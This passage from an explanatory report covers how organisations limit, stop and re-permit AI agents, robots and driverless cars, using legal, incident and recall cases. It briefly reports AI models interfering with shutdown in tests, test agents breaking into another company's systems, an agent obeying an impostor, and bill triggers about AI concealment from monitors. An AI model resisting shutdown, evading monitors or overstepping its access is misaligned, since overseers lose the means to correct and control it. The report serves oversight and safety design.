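| Computing power or electricity | The cloud company, data centre or electricity supplier | Work already passed to other companies' computers |

In an emergency, the office should probably freeze the bank account first, because the money leaves from there. It can then withdraw the credentials, stop every copy of the program and cancel any scheduled payments. Cutting the power first would leave those payments in place and could damage the records staff need to find them.

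None of these measures can recall a sent message or a completed payment. Perez therefore suggests delaying the final step of some actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the bank held the agent's payments for two hours, anyone who noticed a fault within that time could still cancel them. Suppliers would wait slightly longer for their money, which seems a minor drawback.

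Different companies usually control these halting points. In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences before it knew the source, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later. The owner of a system can therefore keep an agent out without the developer's help, but this does not protect the agent's other targets.

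In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The tests used artificial situations, so they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. They are still reason enough not to depend on a model's cooperation. Shutdown controls should rely on parts the model cannot alter, such as the bank's payment cap or a server the agent has no permission to change. The office should check that the agent's account cannot create new credentials or raise its spending limit.

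An agent may also obey the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrative control to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. An office could let any employee pause its agent, but require proof of identity before anyone could delete files or transfer control.

The office also needs a way to notice when an agent is going wrong, which may happen gradually, with each step looking reasonable. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average three to four steps before they happened. That is enough warning only if the monitor can pause the agent automatically, because the agent may take four steps before anyone reads the alert.

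The office can practise stopping the agent on a test account that holds no real money. Staff give the agent a long task, withdraw its credentials halfway through, and watch the account for a day. If another payment goes out, they have missed a scheduled job, a second copy of the program, or a connection that stayed open after they changed the password.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

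To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method and excluded another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each incident. They recorded what had stopped the system or, if nothing had, whether anything could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements personally or by applying rules written in advance.

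In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In one of these, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. In the other 241 incidents, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies and other private organisations stopped 76 systems, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A stop built into the system worked in only 32 incidents.

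The database collects reported harms, and people are less likely to report a fault that someone stopped in time. Perez also counted a system as not stopped if its owner withdrew it only after the harm was complete. These figures therefore do not mean that four out of five faulty AI systems run unchecked.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technical means.

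| Type of harm | Incidents with something missing | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational, such as false or fabricated content | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

Legal authority was the missing element in 80% of these incidents overall, but this figure depends heavily on one of Perez's rules, which classed deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 incidents classed as legal gaps. Someone who thinks the main problem with deepfakes is the lack of a reliable way to detect them could class all 249 as technical, which would reduce the legal share to about 41%.

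Using language models to classify the incidents adds more uncertainty. The two models agreed on only 60% of incidents when classifying whether a stop was feasible, and Perez resolved the disagreements. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing harder and more serious ones, and changed the classification of five.

Among systems acting largely on their own, 35 incidents had such a gap, and the technical means were also missing in 30 of them. Of these 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the data provide little evidence about an agent that pays invoices. They are more relevant to the hospital, which should make sure a working stop exists before spending much time deciding who may use it.

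### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. It passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

Three days later, Perez reports, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

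The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method, and the government validated this fix. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

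A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model worldwide. But Anthropic had no finer control, so it had to cut off far more people than the government had asked. A customer choosing an AI supplier could therefore ask whether the supplier can suspend access for one account or country, or turn off one function, without stopping everything else.

The episode was a fairly mild test of how withdrawing a model affects customers. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year could do much more damage.

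### Stop duties in law

The Commerce Department used export controls because no American law on AI lets officials halt a running system. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law.

Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation, rather than to a service or its use. None of the 40 covers the computing hardware or power supply, and none specifies who may approve a restart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies for delaying development or holding back a release, but those policies do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

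Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. But the Act does not define a safe state for an AI system, or specify who may order a stop and on what evidence.

Another provision requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and to inform the provider and the authorities. This is hard for an organisation that cannot examine the model. Like the other high-risk duties, the stop requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a buyer can use its contract to specify the safe state and who may order a stop.

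The main proposal in the United States is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act after any of these incidents:

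- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of what it can do or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The response would have to be proportionate. The bill tells the secretary to consider requiring that companies be able to take graded measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

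A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during that review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. By October the bill had got no further than a House subcommittee.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not have applied to either. An emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, and in June the government had pointed only to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether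 the exclusion covered them.

California's proposal would let officials act earlier. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The agencies' report of 16 November would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but a company could ask a court to suspend it.

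The developer would still have the first duty to contain the problem. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would also have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and that independent experts would test these regularly. This preparation and testing may be more useful than the emergency power, because an order to shut down would achieve little if the company had never practised shutting the system down.

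California does not yet have this power. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Governor Newsom's administration has drafted legislation. Newsom wants it passed before he leaves office. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) notes that legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026.

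### Objections to kill switches

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would have the power to stop an AI system, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. A government might use the power against a company it disliked, or act on weak evidence because it feared being blamed for a disaster.

This is a good argument for strict rules but a weaker one against having any law. The June withdrawal showed that the US government can already force a model offline. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the country has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

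The appeal in the federal bill offers limited protection, because a company could lose several days of business before getting an answer. Perez proposes that an emergency order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. This is a sensible addition, because a company would not have to prove its system harmless to restart it.

Shutting down a widely used model could also harm people uninvolved in the incident. If the hospital's dispatch program relied on a hosted AI model to plan routes, suddenly losing access to it might leave all 20 robots idle and the wards short of linen. Both American proposals address this by allowing measures milder than a full shutdown. But the hospital cannot assume that a milder measure will be enough, or that the developer can carry one out.

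Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum service going without AI. The hospital can prepare without waiting for a law by switching off the model for one shift, with the robots following fixed routes and porters making the urgent deliveries. The number of late deliveries would show how much the hospital depends on the model.

Downloadable models are harder to shut down. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer cannot switch those copies off. Al Bayan reports that California's proposal acknowledges that models on independent servers are difficult to disable.

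Even a downloaded model needs computing power, and it needs accounts and credentials to do much outside its own computer. Perez proposes an emergency power over the companies that provide these services. This power would help when someone rents the computers but not when they own them, and the companies may be in several countries. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies, domain registries and internet service providers had to rely on voluntary cooperation. One participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything.

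Other researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. These chips could stop a downloaded model running on someone's own hardware, but only if that hardware contained them. They would also create a new source of common-cause failure, because one mistake in the renewal system could stop hospitals' computers as well as those running dangerous AI.

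An office that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids the risk of the developer suddenly withdrawing it. But the office also cannot ask the developer to stop the model, so it needs someone on call at all hours who can stop it.

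## Combining the grounds into a decision

The hospital now has a failure analysis, the maker's claims of compliance, inspection results and a way to stop the robots. Each of these justifies more trust in some uses than in others. A robot may be safe enough to carry linen along a corridor but too dangerous on a ward where patients often fall. So the hospital should decide job by job whether to use the robots, and on what conditions.

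### Permissions instead of a yes or no

A permission can limit five things:

- the tasks, such as carrying linen but not medicines
- the places, such as corridors but not certain wards
- the speed
- the value at risk, meaning the most that one mistake can cost
- the supervision, meaning who watches the system, how often they check it and who can stop it

Each limit should address a particular doubt. Suppose the hospital doubts that the protective sensor can detect people from far away. At full speed, the sensor has to react when the robot and a patient walking towards it are 4 metres apart. At half speed, 1.9 metres is enough, so a speed limit addresses this doubt. An instruction to "use the robots with care" doesn't address any particular doubt, and nobody could tell whether staff had followed it.

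Building a limit into the equipment is better than relying on people to remember it. The hospital can remove a ward from the robots' map, whereas a rule that no patient may come within 4 metres of a robot would fail as soon as the hospital got busy. Similarly, an office can have its bank cap an AI agent's payments.

### Which grounds can make up for others

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. An office can work this out for an agent that pays suppliers. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $5,000 a day and someone checks the account every Monday, a faulty agent could misspend $35,000 between checks. Checking every morning would cut that to about $5,000. An office that could bear that loss can try the agent with very little evidence of how often it fails.

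Being able to stop the system can make up for thin evidence here because the harm builds up slowly and the office can probably recover some of the money. It can't when harm is immediate. If a nurse takes four seconds to press a robot's stop button, the robot travels 7.4 metres before it stops, so the hospital needs good evidence that the protective sensor works before any robot goes near patients. Stopping the system is also little use against permanent harm, such as the publication of patients' records.

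An aircraft needs strong evidence of safety before it carries passengers because a crash cannot be undone and the crew cannot stop in the air. That evidence has partly relied on pilots. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that aircraft makers currently address safety concerns about automation by having it hand control to a pilot. Replacing one of the two pilots in a cockpit with automation would remove part of that protection, so the maker would need stronger evidence that the automation is safe.

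| What is weak or missing | What can make up for it | When it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of how often the system fails | A quick stop that leaves the system in a safe state | The harm is immediate or permanent |
| A safe way to stop | Strong evidence before use | The system changes too often for the evidence to stay valid |
| Regulation | The buyer's own tests, and duties in the contract | The buyer lacks the access or skill to test what matters |
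| Frequent inspection | Automatic daily checks | The checks can't detect the most dangerous faults |
| A full list of failure modes | Limits on what the system can reach or damage | One unlisted failure could kill someone |

Regulation and inspection are not independent grounds for trust when both rest on the maker's own test data. Suppose a regulator approved the robots after reading the maker's report of 300 sensor trials, and an inspection company then confirmed that the maker had filed the report correctly. If the maker ran every trial in bright light, neither the approval nor the inspection shows how the sensor performs in a dim corridor. The gap in the trials weakens both grounds at once, much as a common-cause failure disables several components at once.

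To check for this, the hospital can cross out every result that came from the maker. If nothing is left, all its evidence comes from the maker. An inspector who ran even 20 trials in a dim corridor would add more evidence than a second signature on the maker's report.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Engineers combine the grounds in an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They usually call it a safety case when it deals only with safety. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before approval.

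*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Smaller claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the smaller claims. The argument explains why the smaller claims together make the larger one true.

For the robots, the top claim might be that they cause at most one serious injury per million robot-hours. Three smaller claims could support it:

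- The navigation rarely steers at anyone.
- The sensor nearly always stops the robot when it does.
- No other failure adds much to the risk.

The last claim would be easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it, since a worn brake could also injure someone. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible, because writers who try to meet that standard will notice what is missing. Where writers can't meet it, they should mark the gap.

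A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. It may show that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the maker tested the sensor with an earlier version of the software. Or it may be evidence that the claim is false, such as another hospital's report of a collision.

To judge how strong a piece of evidence is, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure they describe is

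(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim has a negative score.

Suppose a good sensor misses 1 person in 1,000 and a bad one misses 1 in 50. The good sensor would complete 300 trials without a miss 74% of the time, and the bad one only 0.2% of the time. A clean result therefore scores 0.99. But if the engineer in every trial wore a bright jacket that even the bad sensor could detect, a clean result would be about equally likely with either sensor, so the score would be close to 0.

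Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these scores and think rough ratings such as low, medium and high are enough. The hospital should also be wary of a single percentage for its confidence in the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating such a figure gives trustworthy results in practice.

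### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Eighteen months earlier, the Nimrod's makers had completed a safety case for it. This had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

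In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described what went wrong. The makers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. No one who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The makers handed it over, and officials signed it off, during a slide presentation.

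The Nimrod's 30 years of flying included a history of fuel leaks, which were a warning. But the people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and anyone who believed that could easily treat each leak as routine maintenance.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Their writers tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it dangerous. They also gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors mostly checked whether the writers had followed the right process, not whether their conclusions were sound.

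Even so, he called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two engineers at York University, that no system is absolutely safe and that most enter service with limitations. A safety case should therefore show that the risks are under control, and it better supports permission with conditions than a verdict of "safe".

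### Whether a safety case can be more than advocacy

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, draws the harsher conclusion that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. She argues that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, anyone trying to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and will interpret unclear evidence in its favour. In her view, engineers should instead find and remove hazards while they design the system, then compile that work for the regulator.

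Leveson overstates what the Nimrod inquiry found when she writes that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, old leaks and budget cuts, and recommends keeping the method.

The charge of confirmation bias is harder to answer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of Leveson's criticisms but accept this one as credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that writing a safety case without such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

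Bloomfield and Rushby reply that writers should search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and record each defeater in the case. The writers must then refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

This is a good way to find doubts that nobody would otherwise look for, but it doesn't specify who should look. A maker that wants approval can fill pages with doubts that are easy to refute. The safety researcher Andrew Rae (2013, *Measurement + Control*) agrees that writing down the reasons for believing a system is safe helps against bias, but also wants an outsider with a somewhat adversarial attitude to examine those reasons. The hospital could ask a nurse who dislikes the robots to write the counter-case.

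Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore safety regulator, thinks a regulator should provide this challenge. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says Leveson relies too heavily on the example of the Nimrod and neglects the role of a good regulator. His criticism is fair, but it is less help to a hospital whose robots reached the market on the maker's own declaration.

Research has not settled the dispute. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, though they note that the value of any safety method is hard to measure. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before they wrote a safety case. If this is how safety cases help, the hospital will learn more from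 writing its own, even a short one, than from buying a long one.

The hospital will also need a usable record of its doubts. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers often record doubts inconsistently and with too little detail for anyone to review them later. It proposes recording each doubt on a standard card. For the hospital, the most useful entries would be who raised the doubt and why, which software version and places it applies to, what the hospital did about it, and what risk remains.

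Language models can help suggest doubts, but people still have to check the suggestions. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes earlier work in which two safety experts reviewed a model's suggestions by hand, and proposes automating part of that review.

### The case for the hospital's robots

Suppose the hospital's logs show that two of last year's five navigation errors happened on wards with unsteady patients, where the robots spend a tenth of their time. The other three happened in corridors and on other wards. On the same assumptions as before about the sensor, the expected injury rates are:

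| Where the robots work | Serious injuries per million robot-hours, with a full sensor test every 2,000 hours | With a daily check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors and other wards | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wards with unsteady patients | 5.5 | 3.0 |

With the full tests alone, the corridors and other wards are just within the limit of one. But the nurse writing the counter-case could object that navigation errors use up nine-tenths of that limit, leaving little room for worn brakes or falling loads. The daily check against a padded post reduces the share used by navigation errors to about half.

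Even with both kinds of test, unsteady patients would face three times the risk the hospital allows, so the robots should stay off their wards. This holds even though the average risk across the whole fleet would be only about 0.8 times the allowed level.

The hospital can now write a one-page case that the robots will cause at most one serious injury per million robot-hours in the permitted places.

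| Ground | What the hospital has | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | The maker's analysis, separate lists from a nurse, a porter and a maintenance engineer, and a year of logs | Some failures are probably still missing, and three errors in one year could mean an average of nearly eight |
| Regulation | The maker's declaration that the robots meet the required standards | No outside body has examined the design |
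| Inspection | Full sensor tests by an inspector the hospital chose, and daily checks | The tests included few people who were lying down or in dark clothing |
| Shutdown controls | A button on each robot that cuts the motor power directly, and a remote stop | A person will usually react too late to prevent a collision |

On these grounds, a reasonable verdict would be:

- **Tasks:** the robots may carry linen and meals, but not medicines.
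- **Places:** they may use corridors and ordinary wards, but not wards with unsteady patients. The hospital removes those wards from their map.
- **Speed:** they may travel at 1.5 metres per second in staff corridors and at half that speed wherever patients walk.
- **Value at risk:** they may not carry anything a patient needs urgently, because a stopped robot may stay stopped for some time.
- **Supervision:** anyone may press the button on a robot. Staff check each sensor every morning, and the inspector tests it fully every 2,000 hours.

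The injury rate could still be over the limit. If navigation errors in the permitted places really average nearly eight a year, the rate would be about 1.3 per million robot-hours. This estimate is also cautious because it assumes that every missed person suffers a serious injury, while the lower speed should make many collisions less severe. The hospital could reasonably accept this uncertainty, but it should record who accepted it and why.

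### If the sensor shares a power supply

Suppose the maintenance engineer now reads the wiring diagram and finds that the protective sensor and the navigation computer share a power supply, while the motors have their own. A brief voltage drop could make the computer steer toward someone and stop the sensor from detecting them at the same time, while the motors keep the wheels turning.

The sensor will miss the person whenever a voltage drop causes a navigation error. If voltage drops cause one in ten navigation errors, the sensor will miss about 11% of people overall, ten times as many as before. In the permitted places, the expected rate then rises from 0.5 to about 5 serious injuries per million robot-hours, five times the limit.

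The sensor has still passed its trials, the inspector's report is still accurate and the buttons still work. However, the hospital's calculation assumed that navigation errors do not affect the sensor, and the wiring diagram shows that they do. *Safety Case Development* gives the similar example of a system with two separate channels that is safe enough only "so long as the lanes fail independently". The evidence for that claim has to include an analysis of shared failures as well as the failure rate of each part.

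Testing the sensors more often would not help, because the voltage would probably be normal during the tests. The hospital should withdraw its permission for the robots to operate anywhere that patients use. It could keep them working at half speed in staff corridors, where people can usually step aside, if it can show that a collision there would not cause serious injury. Otherwise the robots should stay parked until the maker has fixed the fault.

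The maker could give the sensor its own battery. A cheaper repair might be to let the wheels turn only while the sensor keeps signaling that the path is clear, so the robot would stop if the sensor lost power. But a sensor with too little power might keep sending that signal when someone is in the way. To test the repair, the engineer can raise the robot's wheels off the floor, stand in front of the sensor and lower the voltage in small steps. If the wheels turn at any step, the permission should stay withdrawn.

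## Changing the level of trust as the record grows

One wiring diagram led the hospital to withdraw its robots from every area that patients use. Suppose the maker has given each protective sensor its own battery, and the robots have passed the falling-voltage test. The hospital has to decide how to let them back in and what would make it withdraw them again, and it will probably decide better now than in the week after an accident.

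### Rules for withdrawing and restoring permission

Four rules cover most cases:

1. Decide in advance which events will reduce the permission.
2. Reduce only the part of the permission that the evidence affects.
3. Before restoring it, find the cause and test the remedy.
4. Restore it in stages.

Deciding in advance matters because people can explain away almost any single event afterwards. It also forces the hospital to choose a threshold. Last year the robots made three navigation errors in the areas the permission would cover. The hospital could review the permission after five errors in a year, or wait for seven.

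| Errors in a year that trigger a review | Chance of a needless review if the average is still 3 | Chance of noticing within a year that the average has doubled to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 71% |
| 7 | 3% | 39% |

A needless review might take an afternoon, so five is the better threshold. It would still miss a doubling more than a quarter of the time, so the hospital needs other triggers too.

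| Event | What the robots lose | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor fails its morning check | That robot stays parked | A repair and a full sensor test |
| Two sensors fail within a week of each other | All 20 robots leave patient areas | A known cause, and a test of every sensor |
| A robot hits a patient | All 20 robots leave patient areas | A known cause, and trials that recreate the collision |
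| The maker updates the navigation software | Full speed in staff corridors | Repeated sensor trials and a month without trouble |
| The maker conceals an incident | All access to patient areas | Tests that the hospital has run itself |

The second row is strict because the fleet should develop only about 0.73 hidden sensor faults a year. At that rate, two independent faults would fall within a week of each other about once a century, so a shared cause is much more likely.

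A limited reduction in trust keeps the useful work going. It also makes staff more willing to report a problem, because they know a report about one ward won't stop deliveries everywhere. But the reduction has to cover every place where the cause might apply. If a robot hits a bed in a corridor and nobody knows why, closing that corridor protects patients only if the cause lies there.

Restoring permission in stages, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, limits the damage if the remedy doesn't work. But a short stage provides less evidence than people tend to think. If two robots run for a total of 600 hours over 30 days in a staff corridor without a failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 200 hours. That is enough testing to expose a badly botched repair, but navigation errors happen only about once in 14,600 hours, so the robots would almost certainly finish the month without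 one even if the maker had fixed nothing. Evidence about rare faults has to come from tests that provoke them, for example by lowering the voltage.

### Waymo's freeway driving from April to June 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes what went wrong the following spring.

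On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo during an incident that month, told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

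In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, all those able to drive on freeways without a person. The company concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car if it might already be inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

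So far Waymo had followed much of the procedure. It cut back freeway driving but kept its city service, and it looked for causes before returning. The public evidence for the remedy was weak. The report NHTSA received on 17 June only outlined the remedy, and the amended version of 2 July lists the changes but gives no test results.

### The return of the fault in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from a later recall filing that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives 5 and 6 November as the dates of the two incidents that California cited. In the first, three cars drove into a construction zone. In the second, another car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back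 traffic.

That same day, Waymo narrowed its approved freeway driving so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both of the company's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and by the end of the month it still had no final remedy.

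| Date | What happened | What it was reasonable to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix had now entered planned roadworks | The cars could miss closure signs, perhaps in other cities too |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones | The April changes did not cover every way into a closed lane |
| 25 June | The cars returned with new software | Waymo had found likely causes, but outsiders could not tell how well the remedy worked |
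| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a closure and one tried to pass police | The remedy was incomplete |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo could not reliably keep its cars away from closures |
| 11 November | California barred the cars from freeways and Waymo paused elsewhere | Freeway driving needed new evidence, while the case for city streets had hardly changed |

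Three times in seven months, then, Waymo restricted or changed its freeway driving, and each time its cars later entered closed lanes again. The reduction made on 6 November was too narrow because it would have worked only if the company had known where its cars would meet closed lanes. NHTSA records that Waymo had also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April as a temporary remedy for flooding, but in May the company had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

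California's restriction was broad enough given the uncertainty about the cause, and it still allowed city driving. Waymo was also right to pause elsewhere. The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, but a fault in recognising cones would affect cars there too. The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, so it can collect the evidence it needs without relying on the software to keep road workers safe.

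To return to California freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This is a better condition than a fixed suspension, which could end without the cars having improved. Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timeline.

### Why a completed recall did not show that the defect had gone

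Every affected Waymo car had the new software by 29 June, which completed the June recall. When a carmaker replaces every faulty airbag with a sound design, completing the recall is good evidence that the defect is gone. Waymo's defect was a way of driving that several different faults could produce, so installing the new software in every car did not show that the cars would stay out of closed lanes.

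The remedy also seems to have had gaps. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A car may not have met that condition when highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on an open freeway.

A few weeks without an incident after the return would have proved little. The 13 incidents in the June recall fell on only three days in about six months of freeway service. If such days came at random, about once every two months, Waymo would have had a 61% chance of a month without one and a 22% chance of three such months in a row, even if it changed nothing. With the same amount of freeway driving, it would have needed six months without an incident, until about Christmas, to show with 95% confidence that the cars had improved at all.

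Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September instead of waiting. A company can't stop expanding for six months after every fault, but Waymo could have shortened the wait by driving cars with specialists on board past as many closures as possible.

The autumn figures, with 11 incidents in 40 days, look worse than the spring ones. But the fleet had grown and freeway service had spread, so the figures don't show that the new software made the cars worse. A fair comparison would require knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

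### Whether the crash record should have counted for more

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and its overall crash record is strong. WFTV (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, the engineering professor who commented on the San Francisco power cut, said automated cars remain safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

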